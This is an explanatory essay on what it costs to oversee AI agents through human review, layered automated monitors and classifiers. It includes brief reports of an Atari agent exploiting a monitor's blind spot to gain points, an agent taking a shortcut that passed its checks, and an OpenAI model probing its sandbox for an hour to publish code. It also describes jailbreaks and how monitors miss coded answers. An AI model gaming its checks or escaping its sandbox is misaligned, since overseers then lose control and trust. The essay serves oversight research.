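Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs for wrong figures he had planted. When he told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, though the true rate was 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs. Wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test covers one model with the costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence of how people behave.

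### Why the cheapest policy is all or nothing

The cheapest policy is to review either every return or none. If H is $5,000, full review costs $237 a return, no review costs $505, and reviewing a random half costs $371, the average of the two. The cost changes linearly with the share of returns reviewed, so it is lowest at one end of the range. Huang and colleagues similarly find that a worker deciding how much to delegate does best by handing over all of the work or none of it.

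Behaviour can therefore change suddenly. A slight improvement in the model, or in a worker's ability to spot its errors, can move that worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. Lijo's AI reviewer came close to this pattern. A full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 600, so checking saved time on average once more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. The reviewer checked either every line or none in 96% of reviews, and switched between the two at a fault rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

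The argument applies to tasks that look alike. If the accountant can see in advance that returns with foreign income fail more often, the firm should apply the break-even to each group separately, and may then review every return in one group and none in the other. The firm also has reason to review a few of the returns it would otherwise skip, because the formula depends on the failure rate and the firm has to keep measuring it.

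### When errors spread

The straight line becomes a curve if unchecked errors lead to more errors. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file. The edit produces misleading output, which makes the agent's next diagnosis worse.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model of this. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c_r the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action when errors don't spread. A further number, β, sets how strongly they do spread. The expected cost per action is

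T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. The harm includes the square of a, because an unchecked error does more damage when other unchecked actions build on it. If β is zero, the line is straight again, and the firm should review everything when h is above c_r and nothing when it is below. If β is positive, the cost is lowest where the curve is flat:

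−c_r + h + 2βha = 0, which gives a* = (c_r − h)/(2βh)

With β = 1.5 and h = 0.3c_r, the unreviewed share a* is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, so the firm should review about 22% of actions. (The book describes this harm as "a third" of the review cost, which would give an a* of 0.67.) If h rises to 0.8c_r, a* falls to 0.08. Once h reaches c_r, the firm should review everything.

In the first case the best mixture costs 0.73c_r per action, while reviewing nothing costs 0.75c_r and reviewing everything costs c_r. The best mixture therefore saves only about 3% over reviewing nothing, which is small compared with the uncertainty about β and h. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated β or h, and they also assume that a reviewer catches every error. The model helps explain why reviewing only some actions can be best, but it is not yet a sound basis for setting a review rate.

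Some evidence suggests that agents' errors cluster. Yan and colleagues analysed logs from coding agents and 950 runs of a test in which agents faced competing objectives. In both datasets, knowing an agent's earlier errors improved predictions of its later ones. This could be because one error leads to others or because some tasks are unusually hard. The researchers could adjust for only some of the differences between tasks.

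Reviewer fatigue is another reason to have a person check only some of an AI's actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe. Suppose a reviewer who reads everything catches 70% of failures because she is tired. If she reads only the riskiest third, which contains 90% of the failures, and catches 95% of those, she catches about 86% of all failures with a third of the work. The paper's own results come from modelling, not tests on people. The benefit also depends on picking the right third, which may be difficult, since people who labelled 125 agent actions by risk for the paper agreed only moderately.

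### Christiano's ratio and the price of feedback

Christiano compared the cost of oversight with the cost of running the AI system rather than the cost of human labour. He was discussing reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and learns from the scores they receive. If the overseer costs ten times as much per action as the system, it must score fewer than a tenth of the actions for oversight to cost less than the system. If it costs k times as much, it must score fewer than 1/k of them.

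The accountant's review costs 20 times as much as the agent's run, so by this standard the firm could review fewer than one return in twenty. But the ratio doesn't account for the harm a missed failure does, and when that harm is $5,000, reviewing every return is cheapest. The ratio matters to a developer whose rivals train on cheap automatic scores, and who would fall behind if careful oversight multiplied the cost of training. Even then, Christiano thought a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether.

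Arbital's *Efficient feedback* explains why overseeing an AI requires repeated human work. A developer can label a set of photographs once and use the labels to train many image classifiers, but someone who scores a system's answers to questions has to start again when the system changes, because it then gives different answers. A new version may also lead its users to ask different questions.

He suggests three ways to reduce the human labor that oversight requires. Developers can train a second model to predict human scores, then train the system mostly on its predictions. They can also ask people only about the cases that would teach the system most (active learning), or combine a few human scores with a large amount of unscored data (semi-supervised learning). For the first method, he sees an advantage in having people say which of two answers is better, because comparisons still work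 as the system improves, whereas a fixed scale would need constant adjustment.

These methods reduce the number of human judgements but don't make each one easier. If the person can't tell a good answer from a bad one, a model that predicts her scores will learn her mistakes.

### Where to spend a limited review budget

Most organisations have fewer reviewers than the formulas require, so they need to choose what to review. Reviewing the cases where the AI is least certain is a poor use of a reviewer's time if the answer hardly matters or the reviewer is just as uncertain.

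*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests a score for selecting cases that combines the stakes with what the human is likely to add. The experiment used 25 pairings of a human reader with a task, and budgets covering 5% to 50% of cases. Under one set of payoffs, the combined score beat a score based on the stakes alone at every budget. Under another it led or tied at most budgets, and under a third, included as a control, it had no consistent advantage. So a firm has to know what its errors cost before it can tell whether the combined score is worth using.

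The gains from targeting human checks can be modest in real data. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that learns which tasks need more checks as results from earlier checks come in. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of evenly spread checks with up to 22.7% fewer checks, but in a real survey of more than 2,000 people, it needed only 4.5% fewer.

A person supervising an AI on one long task has to choose when to review its work. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a job with T stages, of which a person can review only K, and searches for the schedule that best balances quality against cost. An early review can guide all the later stages, while a late one covers more finished work, though much of that work may rest on an earlier mistake.

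Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, begins with a quality target instead of a price for harm. If reviewers repair every error they catch, the smallest share of outputs they must review is

(target − agent's accuracy) / ((1 − agent's accuracy) × catch rate)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, so they must review at least 85% of the outputs to reach the target of 80%. For the tax agent, a target of 95% requires reviewing 62.5% of returns. A target of 99% is impossible, because only 98% of returns would be correct even if all of them were reviewed. In that case the firm needs a better agent or reviewer, or has to keep having people do the work.

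The best way to divide oversight effort among tasks also depends on how its cost grows. If every extra hour of oversight costs the same, the best plan in Azevedo's model is to oversee only the most favourable tasks. If doubling the effort on one task quadruples the cost, the best plan is to spread effort across tasks. Azevedo assumes the second, which is plausible because reviewers tire, but this assumption largely determines the model's answer about how to divide effort.

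Azevedo also warns against judging an agent by its corrected work. If an agent is right 67% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the finished work might conclude that the agent is nearly ready to work alone, but removing the reviewers would more than triple the error rate.

### When to take back control

Reviewing outputs is less useful when an agent works on one project for days and its mistakes accumulate. The supervisor then has to decide when to take over and when to hand the project back. Azevedo's model estimates roughly how long a workflow with declining quality can run before someone has to step in. The limit is the gap between current quality and the minimum acceptable quality, divided by the rate of decline. If finished work is 90% right, the minimum is 80%, and quality falls by one percentage point a month,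 the limit is about ten months. It is shorter for more complicated workflows.

Yan and colleagues time handovers between human and AI by incidents rather than a fixed schedule. In their model, each incident raises the chance of another, and this effect fades over time. A human can work on the project with AI assistance and spend effort on checking, or let the AI work alone. The model penalizes handovers in either direction, which discourages constant switching. The researchers trained a controller by trial and error in a simulation. It learned to seek a human takeover more urgently after a cluster of incidents and to hand the project back to the AI after a quiet period.

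In simulations that began with the AI in charge, the human's share of the time rose with how strongly errors triggered further errors, from 0.9% at half the baseline strength to 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at 1.5 times the baseline. The human's share fell from 76.0% to 13.7% when the fixed cost of human work rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline. The trained controller did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout.

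These percentages come from an invented project. Yan and colleagues assume that checking weakens the spread of errors but doesn't change how severe each one is, and that the supervisor learns about incidents promptly. If the supervisor learns late, errors can accumulate before anyone takes over, which would favour more continuous supervision. The model also leaves out emergency stops, so the supervisor can make a handover more likely but can't make it immediate.

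### Who pays for a missed failure

The calculations so far assume that whoever decides on review bears the full cost of any harm, but firms often bear only part of it. Suppose a bad tax return does $10,000 of harm, and the accounting firm bears a tenth of that. An unreviewed return then costs the firm $105 and a reviewed one $157, so the firm saves $52 by skipping review. The total cost to everyone, including the firm, is $1,005 without review and $337 with it, so skipping review raises the total by $668.

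Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this problem at the centre of a model of the whole economy. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify:

wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes to learn whether the work was done well, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. They consider a task safe to hand to an agent when automating it costs less than the human wage and verifying it costs less than the most anyone would pay for verification. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what they call the Runaway Risk Zone.

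They predict that this zone will grow because computing power keeps increasing, while people gain the experience needed for verification mainly by doing the work themselves. If agents take over junior staff's routine tasks, fewer people will become experts. In their simplified model, halving people's practice eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of verification.

Much of this prediction follows from the model's assumptions. The model takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assumes that people get less practice as agents improve. The link between experience and the cost of verification is also less secure. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers suppose that experts' pay rises faster with experience than their speed does, and by their own formula, less experience would then make verification cheaper. They cite evidence that demand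 for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but this supports only one step in the argument.

They also assume that only verified work adds to useful output, and treat the misaligned part of unverified work as a drain on resources. This assumption is too strict for many tasks. The unchecked agent gets nine of its ten returns right, and if a bad return does $1,000 of harm, using that agent is the cheapest option even after counting everyone's losses.

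Catalini and colleagues' explanation of why firms deploy unverified work is more convincing, because it depends on little of the rest of their model. A firm spends on verification until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in liability. If it pays for almost none of the harm, it will verify almost nothing, and a competitor that checks more carefully will have higher costs. The paper only sketches this part of the model, but the tax example produces the same result using only arithmetic.

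The same thing can happen inside a firm when an employee does the checking and the employer bears the loss. Huang and colleagues show that an employee who is poor at spotting AI errors may sensibly delegate everything and check very little, which leaves the employer worse off than before the AI arrived. A better model can worsen the problem with some employees, because it gives them less reason to check.

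Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the harm. If the accounting firm had to pay the full $10,000, it would review every return. But a court can make the firm pay only if someone can trace the loss to the agent's mistake. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that this requires a record of what the agent read, decided and did.

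## What human supervisors cost and how much they catch

In the tax example, the reviewer was assumed to catch 80% of failures at a quarter of the direct cost. That cost is close to what OpenAI measured across professional tasks, but the catch rate looks optimistic. In a 2026 experiment, programmers checking an AI agent's code fixed only 39% of its hidden defects.

### The Atari experiments

In 2017 few AI agents did anything consequential, so in *Trial without Error* Saunders, Sastry and colleagues measured the labour of continuous supervision using agents that learned three Atari games by trial and error. Since losing at Atari harms nobody, they chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes. The agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong, avoid shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders, and avoid losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

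A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. A monitor trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

The monitor let no catastrophes through in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but the goal was zero. An earlier version of the monitor didn't recognise the danger in the top right corner, and after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait there for its pursuer to kill it, which let it replay part of the level for extra points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used for training, and this reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

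Agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent kept partly forgetting what it had learned, so it still needed the monitor even when well trained.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations. Training the monitor required 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, which took about four and a half hours to collect. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If attempts had been that rare from the start, collecting the 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. For Montezuma's Revenge,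 a game in which agents at the time needed about 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, the estimate was at least a year.

A safer agent takes more of a person's time to supervise, because the person has to watch more good behaviour to see each failure. Monitors built on language models can follow written rules, so developers no longer need 120 examples to teach one a simple prohibition. But anyone who wants to learn from an agent's real failures still has to wait for them to happen.

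### What 36 reviewers missed

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it failed an automatic check, which made the problem obvious, and on the last two it passed the check but contained a defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

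Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the required check. In 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 cases the participant tested something that the task's requirements made risky, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Five times, the participant misread that evidence. Another four times, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

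One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would have been sensible but would not have revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero. To find the defect, a supervisor needed an idea of what might be wrong, which is harder to supply than more effort.

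Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, so a manager can't rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which work needs a second look. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when each was compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that doubling review time would double the catch rate.

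Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second group had only six people. Success also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results, but practice could explain some of that.

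The 39% figure varied by task, from 8% to 75%, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been real. But a third of the tasks contained a hidden defect, and reviewers of a good agent would see defects far less often and might pay less attention. If the accountant in the tax example caught 39% of bad returns, review would be the cheapest option only when a missed failure did between about $3,000 and $4,600 of harm, compared with $1,650 to $13,150 if the accountant caught 80%.

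### Where the effort goes

Developers do some of their oversight before the agent starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and drew up plans with the agent. They rarely watched it run. They talked most about reviewing the finished code.

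Supervisors take longer to review an agent's code than their own, because they have to understand code they didn't write. They also have to repeat the review whenever the agent fixes something, since the fix may have changed other parts of the program. A 20-minute review becomes an hour if the agent needs two corrections.

To save time, the developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent when they were working with unfamiliar tools. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. Relying on passing tests would have failed in the Python experiment. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar tools seems even riskier, because developers then check less where they are least likely to notice a mistake.

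These shortcuts are reasonable for a prototype that nobody will depend on, and several developers used them that way. The interviews include no time measurements. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents run.

Outside professional software teams, the largest body of evidence comes from users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 by what the user cared about, such as autonomy or affordability, and whether the user had got it.

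About 45,000 of the posts described an outcome. Users got what they cared about in 76% of the posts about saving time and 68% of those about whether the agent did the task, but in only 29% of the 1,914 posts about the work of supervising it. The supervision figure was below half for every group of values the researchers examined, from 47% among users concerned with autonomy to 10% among those concerned with who can use the agent.

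The figures probably exaggerate the burden. People tend to mention supervision when it annoys them, and the 1,914 posts are only about 4% of those with an outcome. The figures are also counts of posts, so one frustrated user could appear many times.

The posts are more useful for showing which kinds of supervision bother people. One user had a standing rule that the agent could send nothing without approval, and gave attention only to that decision. Others were content to read a record afterwards. Complaints were mainly about requests that came during a run. One user's computer kept asking permission for steps the user had already authorised, and another user's approval windows never appeared on the machine where the agent was running. Ma and colleagues conclude that checks before or after a run burden users little, and that the main burden is having to answer while the agent works. This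 favours a few well-placed approvals over many small ones, provided the user can predict which actions will matter.

### Right answers by the wrong route

A reviewer who checks only results can approve work that an expert would reject. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. (Passi also worked on the developer interviews, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

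In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

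A second task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher checked this work by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier. This check takes seconds, but it can't catch every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look right.

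Reading everything the agent did would catch more, but it would take longer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. The fieldwork doesn't show how often agents take bad shortcuts, so we can't tell from it whether that half-hour would be well spent. It suggests that the best checks come from people who know the subject well enough to invent something like the leg plot, and their time is expensive.

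### Review time against direct work

In OpenAI's GDPval figures, experts took 27% as long to review an AI draft as to do the task themselves. Using GPT-5's drafts without review would make the work about 90 times as fast, but it would be only 1.12 times as fast if an expert reviewed every draft and redid those that fell short.

When the model's draft isn't good enough, asking for another looks better than redoing the work. If each new draft has the same 39% chance of being good enough, the expert gets an acceptable one after 291 minutes on average, 1.39 times as fast as working alone. This estimate is optimistic, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

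Randomised trials measure the whole process, including any time people spend checking and repairing the AI's work. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each of 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, according to the summary in *IACDM* (2026). Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. METR partly attributed this to the effort of reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions, as *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) notes.

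In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports METR's view. It found a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, which are the tasks they were most likely to withhold.

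Both trials used tools from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how much today's agents speed people up. The first trial's gap between believed and measured speedup is probably less outdated. People who can't tell whether an AI tool is saving them time will struggle to judge how much time they can spend checking its work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to track 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, output per developer, counted in pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval), had nearly doubled, as had the number each reviewer handled. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes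 without comment.

Yet the company didn't reverse or repair more of its changes afterwards. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers compensated for its loss. There may also be damage that takes longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify. Data on 22,000 developers from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, is less reassuring. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). He and colleagues studied far fewer developers, but their estimate of the gain in output is more trustworthy because they compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI.

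### Driverless taxis

Human supervision is much cheaper when the machine can detect that it needs help. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. At those rates, an assistant would be busy for 30% to 80% of a shift, leaving spare capacity for when several cars need help at once.

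Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, compared with one driver per car for ordinary taxis. The number of cars on the road per assistant would be lower, because some cars are always charging or parked.

Assistants mostly answer questions, such as whether a blocked lane is really closed, while the car drives itself, so the ratio reflects how often cars request help. This help gives no protection when a car misjudges a situation without detecting the error, which is like a hidden defect in code. For those errors, robotaxi companies need other evidence, such as crash records over millions of miles, and few users of AI agents have anything comparable.

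### Why rarer errors make vigilance dearer

Suppose that checking an item costs a reviewer e in time and effort, that a share p of items contain an error, and that the employer pays a bonus B only when the reviewer catches one. A reviewer who checks can expect to earn p × B per item, so checking is worth the trouble only if

p × B ≥ e, which means B ≥ e/p

If careful checking costs $10 of effort and the error rate is 1%, the bonus must be at least $1,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, it must be at least $10,000. If careful checking finds only 80% of errors, the minimum bonus at a 1% error rate rises to $1,250.

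The employer still pays an average of $10 an item ($1,000 on one item in a hundred), which equals the cost of the effort. The cost of each error caught rises, but it would rise in the same way for a conscientious reviewer on a fixed wage. The bonus adds a risk for the reviewer, who has a 37% chance of earning nothing after checking 100 items. The employer also needs a way to confirm that a reported error is real.

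Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, where the employer can see only whether the finished work is correct.

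If the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who is paid for correct work and approves everything unread still gets paid for 99 items out of 100. Checking perfectly adds just one more payment. To make $10 of effort per item worthwhile, the payment must again be $1,000, but the employer now owes it on every correct item instead of one in a hundred, so the average cost rises from $10 an item to $1,000.

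Yin and colleagues show that cleverer pay rules, such as a large prize for a nearly perfect record, might slow this growth but can't stop it. As long as pay depends only on accuracy, it must rise without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their model excludes fines, professional pride and the fear of dismissal, which keep some real reviewers attentive for ordinary wages. Wharton thinks professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

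Rare errors also give reviewers less practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker whose skill grows from dealing with the AI's failures and fades when the AI does the work. To avoid losing skill, the worker must stay actively engaged in at least this share of cases:

forgetting rate / (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

If the forgetting rate is a tenth of the learning rate, the share is 50% when the AI fails one time in ten and 91% when it fails one time in a hundred. For radiologists, the paper's estimate is more than nine cases in ten. The paper cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers of medical scans gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Readers like these give a hospital little protection against the AI's mistakes.

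### Keeping reviewers attentive

An employer facing these costs might delay adopting the AI, let it work unchecked and accept the failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Wharton recommends paying explicitly for oversight and choosing AI systems with predictable strengths and weaknesses, so that people can concentrate on the tasks the AI does poorly.

Review can cost much less when errors are predictable. Suppose that 1,000 documents contain ten errors, nine of them in a recognisable group of 100. The error rate in that group is 9%, so the bonus for a caught error falls from $1,000 to about $111. The reviewer checks only that group, a tenth of the documents, and misses the one error outside it.

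Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar policy in a different way. They found that people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost no benefit. This division of cases works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy, and someone has to keep testing that on the cases the AI decides alone.

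Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer on, say, 5% of items and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. The bonus needed for $10 of effort per item is then $200, or $10 an item on average, however good the AI becomes. Airports use the same idea when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues made a similar proposal to use agents that seek out catastrophes so that the human supervisor would see enough of them.

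Planted errors do no harm if reviewers miss them, because the employer already knows the right answers. But 5% of the review work goes to items that need no review, and the method fails if reviewers learn to spot the planted errors and check only those. The employer can make planted errors convincing by reusing real past mistakes, but regular practice at finding these may not prepare reviewers for new kinds of error.

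## What automated monitoring costs

Software doesn't lose concentration when errors are rare, and it can check an action for far less than a person can. Developers therefore leave most of the checking to monitors and save people's time for the cases that monitors can't settle. They usually arrange these checks in layers, with each layer passing only suspicious cases to the next.

### A million actions

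Suppose an agent takes a million actions at $0.10 each, so the run costs $100,000. The first monitor costs 1% as much as the run and flags 1% of the actions. The second checks the flagged actions for $0.05 each and passes 5% of them on to people, whose time costs $10 per action.

| Layer | Actions checked | Cost per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $1,000 |
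| Stronger monitor | 10,000 | $0.05 | $500 |
| People | 500 | $10 | $5,000 |

Monitoring adds $6,500, or 6.5% of the cost of the run. People read only one action in 2,000, but their time makes up 77% of the monitoring cost. Having them read all one million actions would cost $10 million.

Because human time costs so much, a better second monitor can easily pay for itself. If it sent people half as many cases without losing any harmful ones, it would save $2,500, so the developer could pay up to $0.30 per flagged action for it, six times the original price. A first monitor that flags too many actions is expensive for the same reason. If it flagged 10% of actions and the second monitor still sent 5% of those to people, they would have 5,000 cases to read and the total cost would rise to $56,000.

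Each layer also misses some harmful actions. Suppose ten of the million actions are harmful. The first monitor flags nine of them, the second passes on 90% of those, and people recognise 80% of what reaches them. On average the system catches about 6.5 of the ten, at a cost of $1,000 per action caught. Reviewers who recognised 99% would raise that only to eight, because only about eight reach them. With these numbers, the system is worth its cost if a harmful action does more than about $1,000 of damage and people can still prevent that damage when the alert arrives.

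### False alarms

Even if all ten harmful actions reached the reviewers, 490 of the 500 alerts would be false. The monitors wrongly pass on fewer than one harmless action in 2,000, but most alerts are still false because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. The monitors make the reviewers' job much easier, because up to one in 50 of the cases they review is now harmful.

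A safer agent raises the proportion of false alerts. If it took one harmful action instead of ten, at least 499 of the 500 alerts would be false, and keeping the reviewers vigilant would take more effort.

A developer can avoid paying reviewers to deal with false alarms if the AI agent or the user deals with them instead. Anthropic's monitor for coding agents wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, or about 4,000 per million. Reviewing those at $10 each would cost $40,000, but the agent usually just tries another approach. When a chatbot's filter wrongly blocks a harmless request, the user gets a refusal.

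### How Anthropic made a filter cheaper

The best-documented fall in monitoring costs comes from such a filter, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These models check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse.

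Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But that version raised computing costs by 23.7% and blocked another 0.38% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The second version adds only about 1% to computing costs.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the original filter, which checked questions and answers separately and so could miss an answer that used a harmless word as code for a dangerous chemical. The new filter read each answer together with its question. It had less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempted attack, but cost about 50% more to run.

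They then split the work between two classifiers. The first read everything and cost about a third as much per conversation as the second, which read only the 10% or so that the first flagged. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the pair costs 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from it.

The researchers replaced it with a probe. As a language model produces each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token couldn't cause a whole answer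 to be flagged as harmful.

The finished system costs about a fortieth as much as the single classifier that read questions and answers together. It refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with 0.38% for the first version. The lower cost did not weaken protection. People paid to attack the system found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours of testing.

But 1% is probably too low an estimate for monitoring agents. The classifiers look for one kind of content, and developers can generate plenty of examples of it. OpenAI's monitors have to look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and they use about 20% as much computing power as the work they check.

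The percentage also depends on the size of the model being watched. In earlier work, Anthropic found that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to running costs. If the watched model had cost five times as much to run, the same filter would have added about 5%.

In the example of a million actions, the two monitors cost 1.5% of the run. At OpenAI's figure of 20%, they would cost $20,000, four times as much as the human reviewers. Human time is the largest expense only if the monitors cost less than 5% of the run.

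### Watching whole runs

Agents are also expensive to monitor because a monitor may need to read the whole run so far, as OpenAI's does for its long-running model. OpenAI reported that this model once spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, so that it could publish some code, whereas earlier models had given up.

A monitor that rereads the whole run at every step has to process much more text as the run gets longer. If an agent takes 100 actions of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads each action once processes 100,000 tokens. One that rereads everything so far at each action processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens. The developer can avoid most of this extra processing by storing the monitor's computations on the earlier text, or by sending the full history only to a later layer of monitoring.

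OpenAI uses more layers than the example does. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, all before people respond. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something suspicious.

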